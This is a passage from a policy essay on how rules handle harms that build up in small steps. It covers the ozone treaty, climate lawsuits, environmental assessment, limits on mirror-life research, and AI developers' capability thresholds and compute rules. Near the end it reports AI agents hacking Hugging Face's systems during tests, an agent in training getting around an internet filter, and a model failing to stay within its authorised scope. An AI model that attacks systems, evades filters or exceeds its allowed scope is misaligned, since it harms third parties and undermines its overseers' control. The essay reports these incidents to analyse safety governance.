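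Kahn's remedy, as the website Living Economics summarises it, is to offer people the full range of feasible options in one large choice. Markets offer choices in small units, so only a government can do this, and lobbying or lack of foresight often prevents it. AI fits the pattern in that customers choose the better product each month without voting on the combined effect of their choices. However, Kahn was writing about the loss of services that people would miss, such as trains, which a city can bring back.

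Governments and courts have faced the same pattern with more serious harms. The table compares four cases, the last about an organism that nobody has made yet.

| Case | Who contributes | Is the danger point known? | When the harm shows | What has limited the build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | A small number of producers, and users everywhere | No | Years or decades after release | National limits, then phase-out dates |
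| Greenhouse gases | Almost everyone | No, though scientists have estimated ranges | Over decades and centuries | National targets and some court orders, which have not stopped it |
| Small building and land-use projects | Many separate developers | Seldom | Gradually, as habitats shrink | Duties to assess effects before approval |
| Mirror bacteria | A small number of laboratories | No | Perhaps only after it is too late | Voluntary restraint and refusals of funding |

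### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. A single can of deodorant made no measurable difference, so regulators who assessed each can separately would have approved them all.

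The first responses to CFCs dealt only with aerosols. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. World production fell for a while, but rose again as demand grew for refrigeration, foam and solvents. Voluntary restraint like Johnson & Johnson's was rare. In virtually all of the agency's case studies of hazardous products, companies thought it profitable to carry on.

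The 1987 Montreal Protocol set limits for whole countries. Each industrialised country had to freeze its production and consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut both by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government could calculate it without tracking individual fridges and spray cans.

The treaty adds up different chemicals by multiplying the quantity of each by its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage done by a kilogram of the chemical with that done by a kilogram of CFC-11. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (potential 0.8) had a weighted total of 1,000 + 400, or 1,400 tonnes. After a 50 per cent cut, it could still use 700 weighted tonnes, and it could choose which chemicals and uses to give up first.

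The Montreal Protocol is a working example of something like a risk budget. Nobody had to show that a particular use was dangerous, because the limit applied to the total. Negotiators also didn't know of a level at which the ozone layer would suddenly fail. Scientists had expected a slow thinning, and the Antarctic hole surprised them. Governments chose round percentages, then tightened the limits as the evidence grew. In 1990 they agreed to end industrialised countries' use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

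A phase-out date also avoids the difficulty of counting past releases. Once the limit is zero, any new production outside the listed exceptions is a breach, whereas under an annual limit somebody can always argue that one more tonne would hardly matter.

Several things encouraged countries and companies to cut CFCs. A small number of chemical companies produced most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a common fund. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost about $21 billion and that, even if no other country joined, the benefits to Americans, mainly from avoided skin cancers, would be well over $1 trillion.

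Greenhouse gases lack most of these advantages. CFCs had a limited set of uses, and engineers could find a substitute for each, such as another chemical, a pump spray or a different way to clean circuit boards. When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1997, fossil fuels supplied about four fifths of the world's energy, and nothing could replace them at a similar price. The treaty set binding limits only for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew.

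AI looks more like CFCs in that only a few companies build the most advanced systems, but more like fossil fuels in how hard it is to replace. A fridge without CFCs keeps food just as cold, whereas the abilities that make an AI system dangerous are often the ones that make it useful. A narrower system could do some of the same jobs, such as reading medical scans, but a company that replaced its general assistant with one would have to give up much of what its customers pay for.

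Hydrofluorocarbons, introduced to replace CFCs, spare the ozone layer but trap heat, so in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce them too. A regulator that pushed AI developers towards an apparently safer design would also have to watch for different harms from that design.

The risks from AI are also harder to measure than CFCs, which mix into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can detect them. In 2018 American researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. A later study traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell soon afterwards. AI developers can keep a system inside the company, and no instrument measures the danger it adds. There is also no agreed equivalent of the ozone-depleting potential for adding up different AI risks.

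The ozone treaty also worked because the damage was partial and slowly reversible, which left time to act after it had begun. Common CFCs stay in the air for about 50 to 100 years, and a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would not recover until around 2066. The treaty's success gives little reassurance about a harm that would be complete by the time anyone saw it.

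### "Our share is too small" in court

When negotiations on greenhouse gases produced little, campaigners and some governments went to court. The defendants often argued that their own share of emissions was too small to matter. Glover's bandits could have made the same inefficacy argument about the beans each of them stole.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), states and environmental organisations challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that its refusal contributed too little to the harm for Massachusetts to have the right to sue, especially as emissions in China and India were growing. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. American transport produced more than 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, and the majority held that cutting these emissions would slow the growth of global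 emissions whatever happened elsewhere.

The majority also noted that governments rarely solve a large problem in one step. If a court dismissed every small step as pointless, by the same reasoning that excuses each small harm, nobody could challenge a failure to take one, and the problem would remain.

Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed. He pointed out that new vehicles, the only ones at issue in the case, accounted for some fraction of 4 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, and he considered the link to the loss of Massachusetts coastline far too speculative. After the ruling, the agency formally found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger the public. It withdrew that finding in February 2026, arguing among other things that ending all emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the global climate.

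The Dutch Supreme Court dealt with the argument more directly in 2019. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had asked the courts to order the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government answered that the country produced well under 1 per cent of the world's emissions. The court upheld the order, citing the rights to life and to private and family life, and gave the government two replies.

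First, if one country could use this defence, so could others, and no country could be held to its share. Second, every tonne emitted uses up some of the carbon budget, the total that the world can still emit before warming passes a given level. The court concluded that no reduction is negligible.

The second reply depends on an unusually simple physical relationship. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. The Netherlands emitted about 0.15 billion tonnes a year at the time of the ruling. A year of those emissions would therefore warm the whole world by about 0.00007°C, which is a definite amount, though too small for anyone to feel.

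No such relation exists for AI. If there is a single unknown danger point, a court could not assign each release a fixed share and would have to reason about probabilities, as Kagan does. The first reply applies to AI more easily, because it concerns what happens when every contributor uses the same excuse.

In July 2025, at the request of the United Nations General Assembly, the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. The judges held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies even when the harm comes from the combined acts of many states and companies. They also held that a country harmed by climate change can invoke the responsibility of any single state that has broken its obligations, without pursuing all the others that have.

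A claimant must still prove a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage. The judges accepted that this is harder for climate change than for a local source of pollution, but not impossible. In their view, emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself, but a state breaks the law when it fails to take the care its duties require, for instance by not regulating companies under its control. The opinion does not bind states, though national courts can draw on it.

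Companies have been more successful than governments in arguing that someone else would take their place. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, including those from the fuel it sells. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no agreed percentage for a single company. It also reasoned that if Shell stopped trading some of its fuel, other companies could sell it instead, so the order might not reduce emissions.

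These rulings weaken the argument that the law never reaches small contributors. But in each successful case the judges relied on an existing duty, under a clean air statute or a human rights treaty for example, and on harm that scientists were already measuring. A court asked to stop an AI release would have no record of past catastrophes and, in most countries, no comparable duty to enforce. The courts also moved slowly. Urgenda brought its case in 2013 and won its final ruling only a year before the deadline in the order.

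### Assessing a project together with its neighbours

Environmental assessment laws are meant to identify cumulative harm earlier, before an official approves the next project. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the likely effects of any major action that would significantly affect the environment. A single road or logging permit may not count as "significantly" affecting the environment, even though a hundred of them could destroy a forest.

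From 1978, the rules under the act required agencies to add the effects of a proposed action to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. Under the rules, serious effects could come from actions that were "individually minor but collectively significant", and nobody could avoid a finding of significance by breaking an action into small parts.

Applied to AI, such a rule would require an agency reviewing a company's fortieth release to describe the danger from the first 39, from rival systems and from systems likely to arrive soon. The agency would then see the whole build-up since the first release. But the rule wouldn't set a point at which the agency must stop approving releases, because the act requires agencies only to study and disclose harm. An agency that has done so properly may still approve the project.

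In 2020 the first Trump administration removed the requirement to consider cumulative effects, and in 2022 the Biden administration restored it. In February 2025 the White House council that wrote the rules announced that it was withdrawing all of them, effective that April. Agencies must still consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of what they approve, but the shared definition that required them to count other people's projects no longer exists.

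A month after the withdrawal took effect, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had written an assessment of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found that the board should have examined more closely the extra drilling the line would encourage and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

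All eight justices who took part sided with the board. The majority held that an agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects, even ones that its decision makes more likely. It also held that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable judgement about which effects to study. The agency may still have to study effects of the railway itself that appear later or somewhere else, such as soil washing into a distant river.

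Critics of the decision can say that it lets each agency review one step in a series that no agency reviews as a whole. Its defenders can point to those 3,600 pages. Almost every project is connected to others in some way, and the majority complained that the search for further effects had delayed or killed projects. Both sides have a point, and precautionary rules have the same difficulty with scope.

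The European Union's law on environmental assessment still protects against the combined harm of small steps. It requires assessment for some large projects and lets national governments set thresholds for certain others. Ireland set a threshold of 50 hectares for peat extraction, and the European Commission took Ireland to the Court of Justice. In its 1999 judgment, the court noted that no peat project in Ireland had ever undergone an assessment, although small-scale extraction had become mechanised and was steadily destroying valuable bogs.

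The court ruled that a government may not set a threshold by size alone if this exempts all projects of some type from assessment, even though together they are likely to have significant effects. Developers also may not avoid the law by splitting a project. In a later case about a railway on Spain's Mediterranean coast, the court refused to treat a short section as a minor improvement because it belonged to a long-distance line. Otherwise a government could divide any long line into sections that each seemed too short to assess.

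The loss of Irish bogs is perhaps the clearest legal example of small steps escaping a threshold. The harm the rule was meant to prevent occurred without the rule ever applying. The court looked at what had stayed below the threshold over ten years and concluded that the threshold was wrong, without naming the hectare at which the loss became serious. A regulator could test an AI threshold in the same way, by asking how many releases have crossed it and what the combined effect of the others has been.

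A ban on splitting projects works best when the pieces clearly belong together, as with connected sections of a railway or parts of a single bog. AI updates may share a model, a brand or only some training methods, so a company could dispute whether two releases form one project. The ban is also less effective when the combined effect comes from rivals who never coordinated. European law requires officials to consider how a project adds to others that already exist or have approval, but the last developer to apply can reasonably object to bearing the burden of everyone's earlier choices.

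### Where to stop on the way to mirror life

In all these cases people were responding to an activity already under way. Biologists are now debating whether to stop work toward mirror bacteria well before a danger exists. Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and natural organisms mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and making one may not be possible.

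In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) warned that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, so it could spread unchecked and do irreversible harm. The group had 38 members from ten countries. Some had regarded mirror life as a long-term goal until they examined the risks, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* in The Straits Times.

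Few people defend making a mirror-image organism, which would bring hardly any benefit, but there is disagreement about the research that leads towards it. Mirror-image molecules can make longer-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Zhu (2025) notes that dozens of research groups have studied them over the past three decades. Each step in this research may be useful and harmless by itself, yet bring the organism slightly closer.

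Adamala and colleagues expected a ban on mirror organisms to have little effect on useful research, but they said little about where acceptable work ends. In *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) see two ways people could misread the ban: by allowing every earlier step until the last one is almost trivial, or by forbidding anything that might someday contribute. The second reading has no natural limit, since all of biochemistry adds to the relevant knowledge.

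Evans and colleagues therefore look for barriers, meaning recognisable steps at which scientists must stop while society reconsiders the benefits and risks. They set two tests for a good barrier, that everyone should be able to tell when someone has crossed it and that there should be a moral reason for putting it there. A proposal to allow gene editing only for "serious" diseases fails the first test, because seriousness varies gradually from sickle cell disease to conditions such as deafness. A limit on mixed human-animal embryos based on the animal's intelligence fails the second, because intelligence is a continuous scale and there is no moral reason to stop at rats rather than pigs.

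Their example of a successful limit is the line between editing the cells of a living patient and making changes that the patient's descendants would inherit. It has held for about 50 years. Better gene-editing tools made the line easier to cross, but people still expected scientists to stop there and reconsider. This supports drawing a sharp line on purpose, and it suggests that a line lasts longer if it marks a difference people already care about. A limit of 35 AI releases would be sharp, but it wouldn't mark such a difference.

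For mirror life, Evans and colleagues discuss five possible steps to prohibit, without endorsing any as final. They treat building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, as a reasonable step to prohibit for now. They think lines drawn closer to a living organism are weaker, because scientists and investors who have come that far will want to finish, and a careless or hostile person would have little left to do.

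*A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology by a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, takes that last worry further. It argues that pausing to deliberate works for researchers who follow the rules but does nothing about people who want to cause a catastrophe. Such people can't do the long and expensive early research themselves, so the best protection is for legitimate laboratories not to do it for them. Laboratories would have to stop early enough that nobody could complete the remaining work, even if that meant giving up some useful medicine.

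The two proposals differ over what makes a step dangerous. A pause is enough if the danger lies in what the researcher will do next, but it may come too late if the danger lies in what others can do with the published result. AI developers face both possibilities, and the second is clearest when a company lets others download a model and build on it.

Other scientists think the evidence does not yet justify the alarm. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond current science. He and others call a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a September 2025 workshop that did not try to reach a consensus. One speaker wanted clear technical milestones at which research would stop for a review, another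 suggested the mirror ribosome as a possible red line, and a third thought it was too early to choose any protective measures.

The claim that it is "too early" to act can become a sorites argument, since it may seem just as true next month as today. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe asks people who make this claim to say which signs would show that the time had come and who is responsible for watching for them. In the same article, Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, says that a ban on research aimed directly at mirror life seems a simple request, but that lines at earlier stages of research are much harder to draw.

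Policy has so far followed that division. Several American funders have refused to support work towards mirror organisms, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, among other kinds of research. It also requires an independent body to review any work that could lead to a prohibited result before that work receives funding.

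The American policy also deals with gradual change. Scientists must keep checking their work after approval, and if it may now meet the definition of prohibited research, they must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A project that was acceptable when it began therefore can't rely on its original approval as it changes step by step. The policy's weakness is that its prohibition covers only government-funded research. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would need a new statute.

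Withholding public funding would limit mirror life research more easily than AI, because universities depend on public grants and the leading AI companies do not. Society would also give up much less by forgoing mirror life, since the final product has almost no use. A laboratory would know when it had built a mirror ribosome, but AI abilities often improve gradually, and a developer may discover what a system can do only after training it.

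In late September 2026, scientists and policymakers met in Singapore to discuss how to govern the field. The meeting's co-hosts later wrote in The Straits Times that scientists still disagree about how early in the research to draw a red line, and that no binding global prohibition exists. They suggest that the harder task is deciding how closely to watch each stage, and that scrutiny should increase as research combines abilities that bring a living organism nearer. Someone would still have to decide at every stage whether the work may continue, and at later stages more careers and investments would depend on its continuing.

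## How AI developers and regulators set and apply thresholds

Biologists can still choose where to stop before anyone has built a mirror bacterium, but AI companies have to choose while they are already selling the technology. Many of these companies make that choice in their frontier safety frameworks. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reports in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the American company Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks.

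### How a frontier safety framework works

A company first works out how one of its systems could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a level of ability at which this would become a serious danger, states which safeguards it will have in place by the time a system reaches that level, and tests new systems for signs of that ability. If a system reaches the level before the safeguards are ready, the company has to improve them, restrict who can use the system, or withhold it.

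One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and access controls for trusted users exempt from them. A higher threshold covers AI that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

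These thresholds have the same parts that Manson found in every precautionary rule, and they are just as vague, since nobody has specified how much help is "significant". Whether a model crosses one therefore depends heavily on what the company compares it with. Suppose novices can complete 10 per cent of the steps towards a weapon without AI, and each new model raises that figure by 4 points. Few people would call a 4-point gain over the previous model significant, but after ten models novices can complete half of the steps. Anthropic guards against this in its threshold for new weapons by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

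### Testing after a fixed amount of growth

Anthropic once used a similar idea to decide when to test its models. Its October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold since the last assessment, or when six months of improvements made after the main training had accumulated. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods.

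Under this rule, small increases counted cumulatively. Three releases that each multiplied effective compute by 1.6 would together multiply it by about 4.1 and require a new assessment, even though no single release came close to a fourfold increase.

The original 2023 policy also included a buffer. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still at least a factor of six below the dangerous level. With an assessment at every fourfold increase, a model that passed one assessment would be assessed again before it became dangerous.

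The buffer proved hard to establish. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques did not let it confidently predict how far a model was from the threshold. A safety margin depends on forecasting what the next increase in scale will do, and nobody could do that well. Anthropic considered the danger minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The 2024 revision dropped the fixed factor.

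Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public and some that it uses only internally. This schedule applies however gradually the models improve. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Models released without such an analysis don't change this baseline, so several small improvements can together trigger a new analysis.

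This is a sensible way to count small steps. But in a Risk Report, Anthropic only has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decide whether to go ahead, much as an American agency can approve a road once it has properly studied the damage it would do.

### The European Union's computing-power line

The European Union's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

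The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough formula for the number of operations needed to train many language models, which is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the 10²⁵ threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and put it over the threshold.

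The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Crossing the threshold does not oblige the company to stop, and it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ operations might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

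When a company keeps training its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and expects the company to keep tracking the total computation used. Suppose the first training run took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and each later update adds 3 × 10²³. The fourth update brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, which passes the 10²⁵ threshold and triggers the extra duties, although each update is only 3% of the threshold.

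A new large training run, however, starts a new model with its own count of computing power, so the threshold doesn't limit the total risk from a company's models or from the whole industry. A company can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, without counting the computing power that went into the larger one. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

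Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to make the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this should happen only in exceptional circumstances, so that most businesses can adapt existing models without heavy paperwork.

The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications count together. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the one-third threshold at 10²⁵. A company that makes four modifications of 3 × 10²⁴ each has added 1.2 × 10²⁵. It has crossed the threshold if the modifications count together, but if they count separately, each reaches only 30% of it. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total because the Act elsewhere refers to cumulative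 computing power and to responsibility over a model's whole life.

A running total for each company would still miss a chain of companies. If four companies each add 3 × 10²⁴ operations to the version they received from the one before, none reaches the one-third threshold, but together they add as much as the single company did. A consultation draft of the guidelines would have partly addressed this by also making a company a provider if its modification took the combined total over 10²⁵ for the first time, but the final text leaves this out.

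The computing power used for a modification is also a poor guide to its effects. A short round of training on harmful examples can weaken a model's safeguards while using a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into training the original model. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for modifications below the threshold, even though the Act does not require the modifier to tell the provider what it changed. The firm therefore suggests that providers write reporting duties into their contracts.

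A fixed threshold also starts to look outdated as AI progresses. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would spare ordinary models the extra duties. But the Act's underlying test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level of ability. If the threshold simply rose with the leading models, a model could leave the systemic-risk category without becoming any safer, because its rivals had become more dangerous.

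### "Cannot rule out"

A company can take precautions before it knows that a system has reached a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons.

OpenAI has reasoned similarly about cyberattacks. In February 2026, it took the precaution of treating a new model as having "High" cyber ability, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the next level, "Critical". In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level.

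This wording changes the knowledge condition of the rule. Suppose a threshold lies at 100 on some scale of ability, and the company's tests can show which side of it a model is on only if the model is below 80 or above 120. If the company waits for proof that a model has crossed the threshold, it acts at 120, but if it has to rule out a crossing, it acts at 80. Under the second rule, if each model is slightly stronger than the last, the safeguards will apply before a model reaches the threshold. The worse the tests are, the earlier the safeguards apply, so the company has a reason to improve its tests.

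The company still has to decide how much doubt is enough to justify precaution. An extreme sceptic could never rule anything out, just as Stefánsson doubted that anyone could be entirely certain about the collider at CERN. The line between a confident "no" and a hesitant one is also vague. Even then, the precaution may involve little restraint. OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days after placing it at the Critical level, although the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

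### When does AI research become automated?

Companies watch for AI that can do AI research because it could speed up its own improvement, and other dangers would then arrive sooner. Anthropic has had a threshold for this ability since October 2024 and has revised it repeatedly.

| Version of Anthropic's policy | How it described the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
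| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| April 2026 | Doubling the rate at which AI's overall abilities improve, as distinct from doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | The same, but excluding cases where overall progress is steady or slowing |

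On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two levels from 2025. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had said much the same about Claude Opus 4.5.

The company's automated tests were no longer much help because the model had reached the top of most of them, according to the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model. The decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

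This is weak evidence for such an important decision. The staff worked for the company whose model they were judging, and "replacement" has its own borderline cases. A researcher who gets twice as much done with Claude has not been replaced, but the laboratory may need fewer new researchers.

Anthropic's policy required certain precautions only after a model had crossed the threshold. One was a detailed account of the risks from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Because it was unsure whether the threshold had been crossed, the company decided to take this precaution early and write a report on the danger of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

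Two weeks later, a new version of the policy replaced the threshold for research with a more demanding one. A critic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold just as its models were reaching it. But the current policy also has a separate threshold for AI that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, which requires only a moderate ability to act independently, so the policy still covers the danger that worried Anthropic in February.

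Under the July version, Anthropic would count the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also count the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, the automation of research was a plausible cause, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the speed of progress by starting with a year in which computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled in speed if it achieves roughly that gain in a single year.

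Progress is compared with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. This fixed baseline works well for detecting acceleration that builds up in small steps. If progress speeds up by 15 per cent with each generation of models, no single increase looks dramatic, but after five generations progress is about twice as fast as the baseline.

The exclusion added in July weakens this protection. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut yearly progress from ninefold to threefold, but AI systems doing research bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress relative to what it would have been without AI, but the threshold is not crossed because the observed speed has not changed. Anthropic reasons that the trend may just continue in such a case, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. It also admits that the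 threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, a laboratory that depends on AI for half of its progress has given up a good deal of human control, even if the pace stays steady.

Much can change without either test applying. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The company noted that its own models made the ratings, so the exact figures need outside confirmation. Claude could lead even 90 per cent of this work and still be unable to replace the whole research staff.

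Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and call for milder precautions. The company could base one on its index, for example by promising an independent review of its safeguards once Claude leads half of the company's research, provided that someone other than Claude measures the share.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy uses the term "highly capable" for models that cross the threshold for automated research. The company's commitments to delay development apply only to these models, and also depend on what other companies do.

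Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this unconditional promise and added an appendix on competitors. The current version of the appendix commits Anthropic to delay in two situations.

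- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of this kind, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

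Neither commitment covers what may be the most likely situation. If five companies are about equally advanced and only four are careful, Anthropic has no clear lead and cannot say that every competitor is careful. It could still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so, but it has not promised to.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed OpenAI to relax its normal safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also committed to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

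The difference matters most when companies know little about one another. Without evidence about rivals, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place under its clause, whereas Anthropic's commitments to delay do not apply under its appendix.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a form of the replacement argument that a company can act on. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for, but does not claim that it has already arisen.

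The policy also requires Anthropic to make the argument publicly if it relies on it. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, its Risk Report must explain how the company compares with competitors and what it has done to seek regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its share of the total is small.

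The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI replied that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow in practice. It thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and how other companies reacted.

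Both points seem right, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so having them was not a new reason to revise its promise. Its best reply is that it has since learned, and could not have known then, how little regulation or coordination to expect.

### Do accidents prompt more caution than tests?

Vredenburgh thinks an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on powerful AI. OpenAI's decisions between July and September 2026 are a rough test of a similar idea within one company.

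In mid-July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

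| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls | It could not rule out the Critical level |
| Announced 18 August | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| 1 September | Limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers | Astra reached the Critical level |
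| By 25 September | Paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | The agent that evaded the filter |
| Reported 28 September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The two broadest pauses in training came after incidents. The decisions that followed the capability threshold were narrower and affected how staff worked on Astra and who could use its most dangerous abilities. This pattern fits Vredenburgh's expectation, as does an Associated Press report, although the report linked the September pause to different incidents, in which agents probed American government websites over the summer.

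The last decision in the table counts against her view. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. She doubts that politicians will show such foresight.

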